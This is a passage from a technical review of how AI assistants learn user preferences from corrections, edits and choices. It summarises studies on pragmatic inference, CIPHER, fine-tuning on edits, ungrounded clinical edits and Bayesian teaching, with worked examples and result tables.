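Model A correctly assumes that managers who want decimals make the explicit request two thirds of the time and just give the figure one third of the time. Model B swaps these rates, so the nine replies are four times as probable under A as under B. If both models start by treating the two kinds of manager as equally common, then after "Fell 3.6%", A gives a 50% chance that the manager wants decimals and B gives 67%, which matches the two out of three in the table. B's mistake happens to cancel out the wrong prior. With the right prior, A would also give 67%. It is therefore worth testing whether an assistant infers the right preferences, as well as whether it predicts what users will say.

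People may choose their words more deliberately than the movements Milli and Dragan studied. Sumers and colleagues (2022) tested a method that doesn't assume in advance how a speaker chooses her words. Each of 99 participants advised 28 imaginary tourists picking mushrooms. Some tourists would visit only the patch the participant could see, while others would go on to one or three unknown patches. Participants could tell a tourist which mushroom to pick or describe the value of a quality, such as being spotted. They mostly gave instructions for single visits and descriptions for longer trips.

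The researchers compared several listeners, which used this advice to choose mushrooms in new patches. Perfect choices would have averaged 1.75 points.

| What the listener assumed | Average points |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the literal meaning | 0.79 |
| The same trip length for every tourist (two versions) | 0.83 and 0.91 |
| The actual trip length | 0.93 |
| An unknown trip length, inferred from the advice | 0.94 |

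Inferring the length worked slightly better than knowing it, probably because participants didn't always speak as the model predicted for a given trip. Even the listeners that assumed a fixed length did better than the literal one, so in this case a partly wrong assumption was better than ignoring the speaker's intentions. But the participants had instructions to be as helpful as possible and chose their advice from menus, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who reply in a hurry.

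In the same way, an assistant can estimate how carefully a particular manager states her preferences. If she often leaves out preferences that she later insists on, the assistant should treat her omissions as weaker evidence of what she cares about.

### Pragmatic inference in language models

A language model may have all the information it needs for a pragmatic inference and still not make it. Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, repeated Kao and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Unlike people, these 2024 models favoured exact interpretations more for round numbers than for sharp ones. An assistant with this bias would tend to take "4%" as exact and "3.6%" as approximate.

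The models' knowledge of prices was not the problem, since their estimates of price probabilities correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93. When the researchers put the models' estimates of prices and opinions into the RSA formulas, the results correlated with people's interpretations at above 0.9. When they asked the models directly for an interpretation, the correlations were between 0.37 and 0.53.

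A worked example of RSA reasoning in the prompt raised these correlations to between 0.56 and 0.60. An example that covered only which prices were plausible gave 0.60 to 0.77, while one that covered only the speaker's goals gave 0.47 to 0.55. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from including plausible prices in the prompt. When interpreting corrections, it may be more reliable to ask a model for the priors and likelihoods and then calculate the posterior separately.

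Newer models still have difficulty understanding intended meaning, according to *PragReST* (2026). Its method trains a model to prefer the intended meaning to the literal one, using counterfactual reasoning that the model generates itself, without human labels or a stronger model to learn from.

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi et al., 2026) tests whether GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can learn which speakers' omissions they can reliably fill in from context. The models built structures from coloured blocks by following instructions from two speakers, Pia and Lisa. Each speaker gave 20 instructions, 12 of which left out a colour or a number. The natural guess, repeating the colour or number from the previous step, was always right for Pia but wrong for eight of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions. After each attempt, the models found out what the speaker had wanted.

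In one version of the test, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4. All of them correctly remained confident about Lisa's complete instructions. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1 was 0.6 points less confident with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini 0.28 points and Claude only 0.1.

In another version, the models could ask a question before building. They gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question. The best strategy was to ask Lisa about every omission and Pia about none.

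| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 had shown the clearest difference in confidence, but it asked almost no questions. Gemini asked both speakers about nearly everything they left out. In an earlier study with people, participants who asked any questions did so on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's, though they never got an answer.

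Pia and Lisa left out the same amount, but the natural guess was usually wrong for Lisa. Afterwards, all three models described Pia as easier to follow and incorrectly reported that Lisa left things out more often.

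## Turning edits to text into a written preference

People who use an assistant for writing often fix a poor draft themselves instead of replying. Text has no agreed list of dimensions and no natural scale for measuring them, so it is hard to convert each edit into new weights. Several recent systems therefore have a language model describe the user's preference in words, such as "prefers figures to one decimal place", and add that description to later prompts.

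### The size of an edit as a cost

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, treat writing with an assistant as a repeated task. In each round, the user provides a context, such as an article to summarize. The assistant writes a draft, and the user edits it until it suits her. The assistant's cost is the size of the edit, and it tries to keep the total as low as possible:

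total cost = edit distance in round 1 + … + edit distance in round *T*

The *edit distance* is the smallest number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the user's version. Counting whole words for simplicity, the distance from "Sales rose about 4%" to "Sales fell 3.6%" is 3, for two replacements and one deletion. Changing "rose" to "fell" adds 1, the same as deleting "about", so the distance measures how much the user changed but not how much each change mattered to her.

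Coactive learning uses the same kind of feedback but stores what it learns as weights. Gao and colleagues' method, CIPHER, stores phrases and leaves the language model's parameters alone. Each round has five steps:

1. CIPHER finds the past contexts most similar to the new one (one or five of them in the experiments). Each comes with a short description of what the user seemed to prefer there.
2. If there are several descriptions, the language model merges them into one phrase that keeps what most of them share.
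3. The model writes a draft with this phrase in its prompt.
4. After the user's edit, the model compares the two versions and describes the preference that best explains the changes. If the user changed little or nothing, CIPHER skips this comparison and keeps the phrase it has just used. Otherwise the model would see two nearly identical texts and conclude that the user had no preferences.
5. CIPHER stores the phrase with a numerical summary of the context.

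After the manager's correction, CIPHER might store "prefers exact figures" with this month's sales report and retrieve it for next month's. It doesn't store the draft or the edit, so it can't go back to them if the phrase turns out to be wrong.

### One edit, several preferences

The slides for Gao and colleagues' talk include an edit to a summary about farming. The draft was a paragraph of three full sentences. The user turned it into three bullet points, cut some of the linking words, and replaced "It began" with "Originated". At least five preferences would explain this, and they lead to different summaries of the next article:

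| What the user may want | A next summary that would satisfy her |
|---|---|
| Bullet points | Full sentences, each with a bullet |
| Brevity | A shorter paragraph |
| Notes in place of full sentences | Fragments, with or without bullets |
| One point per line | Separate lines, even long ones |
| Notes on farming, for one occasion | An ordinary paragraph |

Gao and colleagues describe this user's preference as "bullet points". They prompt the model for a short phrase that includes only widely used preferences. In effect, this gives common preferences a high prior, so CIPHER may miss unusual ones. A single short phrase also leaves little room for alternatives.

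*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) uses a fuller prompt. It lists dimensions for the model to consider, including sentence length, formality and punctuation, and asks what the user changed and what she left unchanged. But the prompt for the next summary tells the model to "strongly emphasize" whatever it inferred, which turns a guess about one edit into a firm instruction.

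### How well CIPHER works

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summaries and emails, for 200 rounds each. GPT-4 wrote the drafts and played the user, whose preferences depended on where the source text came from. For example, the simulated user wanted news articles retold as playful stories for young children, and film reviews summarized as questions and answers. CIPHER received the text but was not told its source. The table gives the total edit distance in tokens.

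| What the assistant used | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from past edits | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits, copied into the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, with five stored preferences | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by nearly a third for summaries and two thirds for emails. A version that compared contexts differently reduced it by 73% for emails. Inferring one preference for everything made summaries worse than learning nothing, presumably because a style that suits children's stories doesn't suit notes on an encyclopedia article. CIPHER also used far fewer tokens than copying past edits into the prompt. For summaries it used about 300,000, compared with 800,000 for copying and 150,000 for no learning.

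The large gap between CIPHER and the true preference came mostly from step 4. GPT-4 often failed to infer the simulated user's preference for short sentences or second-person narrative, even when the edits showed it clearly. Merging then made some phrases vaguer, for example by reducing "second-person narrative" to "narrative".

It is less clear why CIPHER did so well on emails. Only about 26% of the contexts it retrieved for emails came from the same source as the new one, compared with about three quarters for summaries. Choosing at random among four equally common sources would give 25%, so finding similar contexts can explain little of the improvement on emails.

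A small test with people supports the results for summaries. Seven people compared 15 pairs of texts, and the majority preferred CIPHER's version to the one based on copied edits in 11 of them. Three others edited a mixture of texts, and left unchanged 60% of those written with CIPHER's phrases and 76.7% of those written with the true preferences. But the researchers told all of these people which style to want, and nobody in the study edited a text to suit their own taste.

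### Training a model on edits

The alternative is to fine-tune the model, changing its parameters so that it produces text more like the edited versions. This avoids putting the preference into words, which is useful if it is hard to describe. Gao and colleagues chose written preferences because a separate model for every user would be expensive and further training could undo safety properties that the developer had tested before release. Fine-tuning also needs far more edits than one manager will make.

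Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analyse three ways to train on the same edits:

- *Imitation* trains the model to write the user's version. It works best when users fix everything that is wrong. If they stop halfway, the model learns to write half-corrected text.
- *Preference learning* trains the model to favour the user's version over the draft. The edit only has to be an improvement, but the data must cover enough kinds of text for the model to learn what makes one better than another.
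- *Cost learning* trains a second model to predict how much editing a draft will need, then trains the first to write drafts with a low predicted cost. It works best when the cost is easy to predict and the original model already produces some good drafts.

The limit on imitation follows from an assumption about users. Suppose that, whatever the draft, an edit has at least a probability *p* of producing the ideal text, and that users are more likely to change a worse text into a better one than the reverse. Then:

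gap between edited texts and ideal texts ≤ (1 − *p*) × gap between drafts and ideal texts

The gap here is the difference between two probability distributions over texts, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If the gap is 0.5 for the drafts and *p* is 0.8, the gap for the edited texts is at most 0.1. If *p* is only 0.1, the gap for the edited texts could still be 0.45, and collecting more edits of the same kind would not help a model that imitates them.

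Misra and colleagues tested imitation and preference learning, but not cost learning, which they found hard to implement. They used 20,000 edits to summaries and 10,000 to emails, all made by a language model, Qwen3 32B. The simulated user fixed everything she disliked in half of the tests and only some of it in the rest. Each trained model then wrote 200 texts for a user who fixed everything. The table shows the average edit distance as a share of the draft's length, so lower is better.

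| Training method | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference learning | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one training objective | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation was much better for fully edited summaries, and preference learning was better for emails. For partly edited summaries, the difference was small compared with the variation between runs, and it disappeared when another language model played the user in the final test.

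The last row is an ensemble. It keeps the separately trained models and chooses one for each request by the lowest score:

score = average edit cost so far − *α* × √(log of the round number / times used)

The second term lowers the scores of less-used models more, so the ensemble keeps trying them. Suppose that by round 100 one model has an average cost of 0.40 after 80 uses, another has 0.45 after 20 uses, and *α* is 0.3. Their scores are 0.33 and 0.31, so the ensemble uses the second model next because its score is lower.

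The ensemble was never the best method, but it avoided bad failures. Misra and colleagues measured how far each method fell behind the best one in its worst setting. The shortfall was 0.16 for the ensemble, 0.58 for imitation and 0.87 for preference learning. Training on both signals at once had almost the same shortfall as the ensemble, so the evidence favours combining the signals but doesn't show which way is better.

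### Edits that a model should not copy

Both approaches assume that the assistant could have produced the user's version from the information it had. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) show in *Actionable Feedback* that this is often false in medicine. They studied 30,000 real visits from over 50 specialties. In each visit, software drafted a note from the conversation and a clinician edited it. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one *ungrounded* edit, which added or changed clinical content without support in the model's input. For example, the clinician might have seen a new test result or spoken to a colleague. A model trained to reproduce such edits learns to state results that are not in its input.

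The 45.6% estimate is rough. An automatic classifier flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers, who reviewed 20 visits, judged 80% of the flags correct. The estimate is the product of those two percentages. A different judgment on one visit would change it by almost three percentage points, and it leaves out any ungrounded edits that the classifier missed.

Jeong and colleagues first divide each correction into *atomic edits*, the smallest changes with a single reason behind them, and then sort them in three ways:

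- A *clinical* edit changes medical content, and a non-clinical one changes only style or layout. Clinical edits may correct an error, add an omission, remove unnecessary detail, make a term more specific (such as "vancomycin" for "antibiotics") or change how certain a statement sounds.
- A *grounded* edit has support in the model's input, and an ungrounded one does not.
- A *global* edit would improve the note for clinicians generally, and a *personal* one reflects an individual's habits, such as a liking for bullet points.

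The assistant should also check the manager's correction against the spreadsheet. If the spreadsheet shows a fall of 3.6%, it supports her change from a rise to a fall, and the assistant can learn to read the spreadsheet more carefully. If she took the figure from a revised ledger that the assistant couldn't see, the assistant can learn to ask for the latest figures.

The researchers couldn't release the real notes, so they built a partly artificial training set. Three small models summarized hospital stays from a public database, and GPT-5.5 edited the summaries to match the content and style of clinicians' summaries. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the edited versions of its own summaries. The table compares the models before and after training on all the edits.

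| Model | Overlap with the clinician's medical terms | Accuracy rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

The summaries came to resemble the clinicians' own but contained more unsupported claims. When the researchers reversed the ungrounded edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement and lost little or no accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries of ten hospital stays and found the same pattern. In eight cases, the original model's summary was better supported than the one from the model trained on all edits. The model trained with ungrounded edits reversed did as well as the original or better in nine.

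Removing personal edits as well gave mixed results, perhaps because the classifier couldn't identify them reliably. It agreed with the nurse practitioners on whether an edit was global or personal in only 13 of 25 cases, and the three practitioners who judged each edit all agreed with one another in only 16. This matters for an assistant trying to learn one user's preferences, because it needs to find the personal edits.

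### Simulated and real edits

Simulated users make these experiments repeatable and supply a known right answer, but they edit differently from people. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4 always changed something when told to revise a draft, even if the draft already had the right style, so they had to ask it first whether the draft was acceptable. The revisions were also drastic. In one example, GPT-4 turned a report of a jewel robbery into a bedtime story that opens with "Once upon a time".

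A language model can rewrite a page without effort, whereas a busy manager will leave a clumsy sentence alone if it is good enough. Her edits are therefore probably smaller and less complete than a simulated user's, and an unchanged draft is weaker evidence that she likes it. Misra and colleagues' partial edits imitate some of this, but their simulated user still edits only to satisfy a listed preference and doesn't add new facts from a conversation, as the clinicians apparently did. The results for CIPHER and the ensemble therefore show that the methods can recover a preference written down in advance, but how much editing they would save real people remains untested.

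### Two newer systems and how they test transfer

A written preference is most useful if it helps with work other than the text that prompted it. *POPI* and *CLIPR*, two systems from 2026, test this kind of transfer but define it differently.

*POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write better descriptions of users. The model reads a few pairs of answers, each with one the user preferred and one she rejected, and writes several possible descriptions of her. A second model then uses each description to judge which answer she preferred, and training rewards the descriptions that make this judgement more accurate. The pairs don't come from edits, but a draft and its edited version would form the same kind of pair.

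Asking a model to summarize a user's taste doesn't guarantee a useful summary, and the training made a large difference. On a test with explanations for readers at five levels of education, before training, a small model wrote descriptions averaging 536 tokens. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the resulting answers to unpersonalized ones only 47.4% of the time, so the descriptions didn't help. After training, the descriptions averaged 53 tokens, and GPT-4o preferred the personalized answers 63.8% of the time.

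POPI tests transfer by giving the descriptions to eight other models that weren't trained with them. With the descriptions, the models' answers beat their own unpersonalized answers in 70.8% of comparisons for explanations and 79.9% for reviews, but only 52.6% for role-play, where three of the eight did worse than without a description. The results show that a different model can use the description, which matters when a user changes assistants. The test users were new, but they were defined by written personas, and their tasks were the same kind as in training, so the test doesn't show that a preference learned from sales reports would help with emails.

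*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, which looks at sample tasks, asks the user about ways in which the options differ, and turns her answers into rules such as "Always serve drinks cold". It then monitors how often she accepts its choices. If that rate drops unusually far below its average, CLIPR checks whether the rules have a gap and may ask her another question. It adopts a revised rule only if the new set of rules does at least as well as the old one on the decisions she has judged since the last check.

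With Claude Opus 4.6 simulating the user, CLIPR chose the preferred option more often than two versions of CIPHER on all three sets of household tasks. It beat the better version by 3.4 to 10.5 percentage points and needed up to 96% fewer calls to a language model. Hyk and Saisubramanian also ran a study with 30 people, using a fixed set of preferences. Of the 55 test decisions, 41 were unlike the examples used for learning. Some changed the occasion or introduced new objects, and others were set outside the kitchen but depended on the same underlying preference.

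| Method | Familiar decisions | New kinds of decision |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 84.0% | 87.3% |
| GATE, which keeps the conversation but writes no rules | 69.5% | 85.3% |
| CIPHER | 61.4% | 80.5% |

CLIPR's rules worked well on new decisions, but so did the plain record of a conversation, which scored only two points lower. All three methods scored higher on the new decisions than on the familiar ones, so the new ones may have been easier. Each decision was also a choice from a fixed list, which is simpler than writing a report.

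### Reading, amending and doubting a written preference

The main advantage of a written preference is that the user can read and change it, which she can't do with weights or trained parameters. In the CLIPR study, 29 of the 30 participants agreed that the rules represented their preferences accurately, though this doesn't show how easily people would spot a wrong rule.

A written preference can sound certain even when the evidence for it is weak. In the earlier calculation, the manager's reply "fell 3.6%" gave a 63% chance that she cared about precision. The note "Prefers figures to one decimal place" omits the 37% chance that she didn't, so a model that reads it next month has no indication that it might be wrong.

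CIPHER can make this worse. Suppose it stores that phrase after one edit, and the manager then accepts four reports with decimals because removing them isn't worth her time. CIPHER stores the phrase again each time. When it next retrieves five preferences and looks for what they share, all five agree because they came from the same edit.

Some mistakes in the experiment persisted. The simulated user wanted summaries of research papers in the style of a tweet, in simple English with emojis. CIPHER's descriptions of this preference in rounds 20, 111 and 193 also mentioned bullet points, which were not part of it.

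CLIPR's check on new rules offers some protection. When a simulated user gave misleading answers, the check rejected 25 of 33 proposed revisions, and accuracy was 2 to 11 points higher than without it. But the check can reject a rule only if past decisions contradict it. If the manager's edits have always made her reports both more precise and shorter, "prefers precise figures" and "prefers short sentences" would both pass.

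A safer note would include both the evidence and the doubt: "Changed 'about 4%' to '3.6%' once, while correcting the direction. May want one decimal place in sales reports." The assistant could then count the manager's later edits separately from drafts she merely accepted, and she could see why it had inferred the preference. Even an accurate note can do harm if the assistant applies it to the wrong task.

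## Measuring how well language models infer a user's weights

An assistant that misjudges what a user wants may have learned badly from her corrections, or the corrections may have contained too little information. To find out which, a tester needs to know how well a perfect learner would have done with the same evidence. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which a computer can calculate this exactly.

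### The flight test

The test adapts the flight task that Lin, Fried and colleagues used to study what people's words reveal about their preferences, but here the assistant sees only choices. In each of five rounds, a simulated user picks one of three flights and the assistant tries to predict which. The user then tells the assistant whether it was right and which flight she preferred.

The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, each scaled from 0 to 1. A user's weight on each dimension is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. This gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 624 simulated users after excluding the one whose weights are all 0. Each user always picks the flight with the highest weighted sum.

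After every round, the assistant also makes predictions for 100 new sets of flights, without feedback. Its accuracy measures how much it has learned so far. Random guessing would score 33%. Since all the weights are equally common, about 40% of users prefer expensive flights, so an assistant can't do well by assuming that everyone wants to save money.

### The Bayesian comparison model

The perfect learner, which Qiu and colleagues call the *Bayesian Assistant*, starts by giving all 624 sets of weights the same probability. Each choice the user makes rules out every set of weights that would have led her to choose differently, and the remaining sets share the probability equally. The Bayesian Assistant then averages the remaining weights and recommends the flight that scores highest with those averages.

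Suppose there were only three possible users, and flights differed only in duration and price:

- The first cares only about price (weight −1).
- The second cares only about duration (weight −1).
- The third cares about price (−1) and half as much about duration (−0.5).

The table shows how each would score three flights. The last column uses the average weights before the user has chosen anything, which are −0.5 for duration and −0.67 for price.

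| Flight | Duration | Price | Price only | Duration only | Both | Average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.80 | −0.50 | −0.47 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.80 | −0.10 | −0.85 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.65 | −0.52 |

The Bayesian Assistant recommends flight 1, and the user picks it. A user who cared only about duration would have picked flight 2, so the probability of that kind of user falls to 0 and the other two kinds rise to 50% each. The average weights are now −0.25 for duration and −1 for price.

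In the next round, suppose the two best flights are a long, cheap one (duration 0.9, price 0.2) and a shorter one that costs a little more (duration 0.3, price 0.3). Under the average weights, they score −0.425 and −0.375, so the Bayesian Assistant recommends the shorter flight. If the user cares only about price, this recommendation is wrong, but it was the best guess from her earlier choices. She then chooses the cheap flight, which rules out the possibility that she wants both a low price and a short flight.

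With 624 candidates, this takes longer. If three flights appeal to equal numbers of users, one choice still leaves 208 possible sets of weights.

### How language models and people did

| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
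| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

The Bayesian Assistant got 58% right after seeing a single choice. Only one language model, Llama 3 70B, reached that level after five. Five of the eight language models improved by three percentage points or less between the first round and the last, so they made almost no use of the later choices. The Bayesian Assistant reached only 81%, because five choices usually leave several sets of weights that fit. When the researchers picked the most informative sets of flights, it was almost perfect.

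The human figures come from 720 people who each played the assistant for one of 48 simulated users. These participants learned more over the five rounds than most of the models, but still fell far short of what the evidence allowed. When they had little evidence, they tended to use simple rules, such as always picking the cheapest flight. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (Van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes the same shortcut in language models.

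### Remedies that failed

Qiu and colleagues tried several ways to help Gemma 2 9B without further training. Its final accuracy, 37% in the main test, barely moved:

- Telling it to reason step by step gave 39%.
- Replacing descriptions such as "2 hr 30 min" with numbers on the 0-to-1 scale gave 36%.
- Extending the conversation to 30 rounds gave 37%.
- Putting the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the user's preferences in the prompt gave 38%.

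The last result is the most surprising, because the model didn't need to infer anything. It had a good description of the user and still couldn't pick her flight, so part of the problem is applying preferences to new options.

To separate the two steps, the researchers asked models to rate the user's preference for each dimension from 1 to 5, then calculated the recommendation from those ratings with the Bayesian Assistant's formula. This raised Gemma 2 9B from 37% to 48% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 51% to 57%, but did not help Qwen 2.5 7B. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with film ratings in *BayesBench*. Larger models were better at working out which of four types of viewer had given the ratings, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of how that viewer would rate another film.

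*Agentic-Priors* (2026) relies even more on a formula. It calls a language model once to estimate what a user probably values, then uses a Bayesian calculation to update that estimate from her choices. On most datasets, the starting estimate was almost as useful when the model was given information about only the task, not the user, so its usefulness came mainly from the model's knowledge of the task. A language model that is poor at updating on a user's choices may therefore still provide useful priors.

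### Training on uncertain guesses

Further training worked much better than prompting. Qiu and colleagues trained three of the smaller models on 6,240 five-round conversations about flights, using two kinds of teacher. One knew the user's weights and always recommended the right flight. The other was the Bayesian Assistant, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. The researchers call training on its guesses *Bayesian teaching*.

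The table shows accuracy after five rounds. All the training was on flights, so the hotel and shopping columns measure transfer to new tasks.

| Model | Trained on | Flights | Hotels | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Nothing further | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Correct answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Bayesian guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | Nothing further | 38% | 41% | 59% |
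| Llama 3 8B | Correct answers | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B | Bayesian guesses | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Nothing further | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct answers | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Bayesian guesses | 68% | 59% | 69% |

The second round of the worked example suggests why a model can learn more from wrong answers than from right ones. If the user cares only about price, a teacher who knows this recommends the long, cheap flight. But nothing in the conversation so far favors that flight, so a model that copies the teacher learns an answer it could not have worked out. The Bayesian Assistant recommends the shorter flight, which is wrong for this user but follows from her first choice. A model that copies many such guesses can learn how a guess should depend on the evidence.

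Two further experiments with Gemma support this explanation. In one, the teacher knew the right answers but recommended a random wrong flight 40% of the time, about as often as the Bayesian Assistant is wrong. The trained model reached only 45%, so mistakes alone don't help. In the other, the Bayesian Assistant started from unsuitable priors instead of treating all users as equally common. Models trained on its guesses still reached 71% and 66%, so the advantage did not depend on a correct prior.

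Training also made Gemma respond to how much a choice revealed. If two flights differ only in price, for example, the user's choice between them is clear evidence of their preference about price. Before training, Gemma did no better after informative choices than after uninformative ones. After training, it did better when the choices were informative, especially if it had learned from the Bayesian guesses.

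One weakness of the flight results is that the same 624 sets of user weights appeared in both training and testing, although with different flights, which makes the transfer results on hotels and shopping important. Hotels had four dimensions, including distance from the centre and rating. Shopping differed more from the training task, since it used descriptions of real products and users who wanted things such as a machine-washable shirt in size XL. Bayesian teaching improved all three models on both tasks, though for Qwen its advantage over training on correct answers was not statistically significant in shopping. Models trained directly on shopping did better still, at 81% to 84%.

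### Real people as users

Qiu and colleagues also had 500 people state their preferences and then choose flights. The untrained models predicted their choices well from the start but did not improve over the rounds. This is probably because most people want similar things, such as cheaper flights. When the researchers limited the simulated users to preferences that real people had reported, untrained Gemma scored about 60%, compared with 37% across all simulated users.

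In a test with typical users, a model that learns nothing can seem to know them well. If most managers want decimals, an assistant that always writes decimals will seem to have learned their preference. To find out whether it learns from corrections, a tester has to include managers who want round numbers.

The trained models improved over the rounds, and those trained on Bayesian guesses did better than the Bayesian Assistant itself. The Bayesian Assistant is a perfect learner only when users' choices never conflict with their weights, but people's choices matched their own stated preferences just 60% of the time. One careless choice can make it permanently rule out the true weights. A likelihood that allows for mistakes, like the one Losey and colleagues use for robots, would avoid this.

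### Beliefs inside the trained models

A model could recommend the right flights without representing the user's preferences. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (October 2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues looked inside the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained, concentrating on Gemma 2 9B. Given the same evidence, the model trained on Bayesian guesses matched the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation in 84% of cases, and the model trained on correct answers did so in 69%. When the first model disagreed, it usually leaned towards the Bayesian Assistant's second choice.

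The researchers then fitted *probes*, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity, to the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs about each of the user's weights. The probes could recover these beliefs from the middle layers onwards in both trained models, but recovered almost nothing from the untrained model. The match was closer for the model trained on Bayesian guesses, with a KL divergence of 0.25 compared with 0.40 for the other trained model. Treating every weight as equally likely would give between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the dimension.

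A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity over conversations with strong evidence of one preference, such as a liking for early flights. They blended this average into the model's activity in other conversations, then checked whether its recommendations changed where that preference implied they should and stayed the same elsewhere. With both kinds of case weighted equally, the recommendations matched these predictions 77% of the time for the model trained on Bayesian guesses and 52% of the time, close to chance, for the model trained on correct answers. Blending in random activity of the same strength had almost no effect, so the disturbance alone does not explain the changes.

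Swapping these patterns between the two models lowered the model trained on Bayesian guesses from 77% to 61% and raised the other from 52% to 61%. The two models therefore differ both in the quality of their beliefs and in how they use those beliefs.

A final comparison supports the same conclusion. The researchers applied the Bayesian Assistant's formula to the beliefs the probes had recovered and calculated new recommendations. For the model trained on Bayesian guesses, agreement with the Bayesian Assistant rose only from 84% to 86%, so the model was already using nearly everything the probes could find. For the other model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so that model had learned more about its users than its recommendations showed.

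These experiments give the best evidence so far that a language model can hold something like a posterior over a user's weights and act on it. However, they cover only one narrow task, and the beliefs were spread across the model. Changing the activity at a single position and layer had no effect, and the successful intervention had to cover eight layers and 33 tokens. Nobody can yet inspect an ordinary assistant's internal activity to find out how much it thinks a manager cares about decimals.

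### Evidence from newer models

Seven of the eight models in the flight test date from 2024, and the other, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025. None had the extended reasoning training that is now standard. The models in BayesBench are from the same generation. The failure to learn after the first round is therefore a finding about older models, and there appear to be no published accuracy figures for 2026 models on the original test. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a version with eight dimensions, but its models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could also ask the user questions.

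*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) is the closest test of a more recent model. It analysed data from 267 people who each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions describing their preferences, and then made 13 new choices. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of the new choices from the earlier ones and 71% from the written instructions. Random guessing would score 50%. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of predictions from the instructions. Results with GPT-5.4 were similar.

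Claude learned something useful from a few choices, but the remaining 11 added only about three points. This could be the same plateau as in the flight test, or people's choices between lotteries may be hard to predict. Without a Bayesian comparison model, there is no way to tell which. Some of the questions also had an answer that almost anyone would prefer, so Claude could have achieved part of the 74% without knowing anything about the individual.

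The instructions did worse mainly because people struggled to write them. When an AI system wrote them, they were about as useful as the choices. When people had to pick which method the AI would use, they chose the more accurate one no more often than chance. This is a reason for an assistant to keep learning from a user's corrections even after she has described what she wants.

Results on longer histories are less encouraging. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports scores on a benchmark in which users reveal their preferences only through their behaviour and choices. GPT-5-Chat, a 2025 model, scored 45.6 on the shorter histories and 41.4 on the longer ones. As in the flight test, training for the task mattered more than size. A system trained for this kind of inference, and built on a model with only 4 billion parameters, scored 62.9 on the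 shorter histories and 51.9 on the longer ones.

### From choices to corrections

The flight test is simpler than learning from corrections, partly because its users never change their minds. In *HorizonBench* (2026), all 25 models were less accurate about preferences that had changed than about stable ones. The assistant in the flight test also knows from the start which four dimensions could matter, while with the manager's reply it would have to list them itself.

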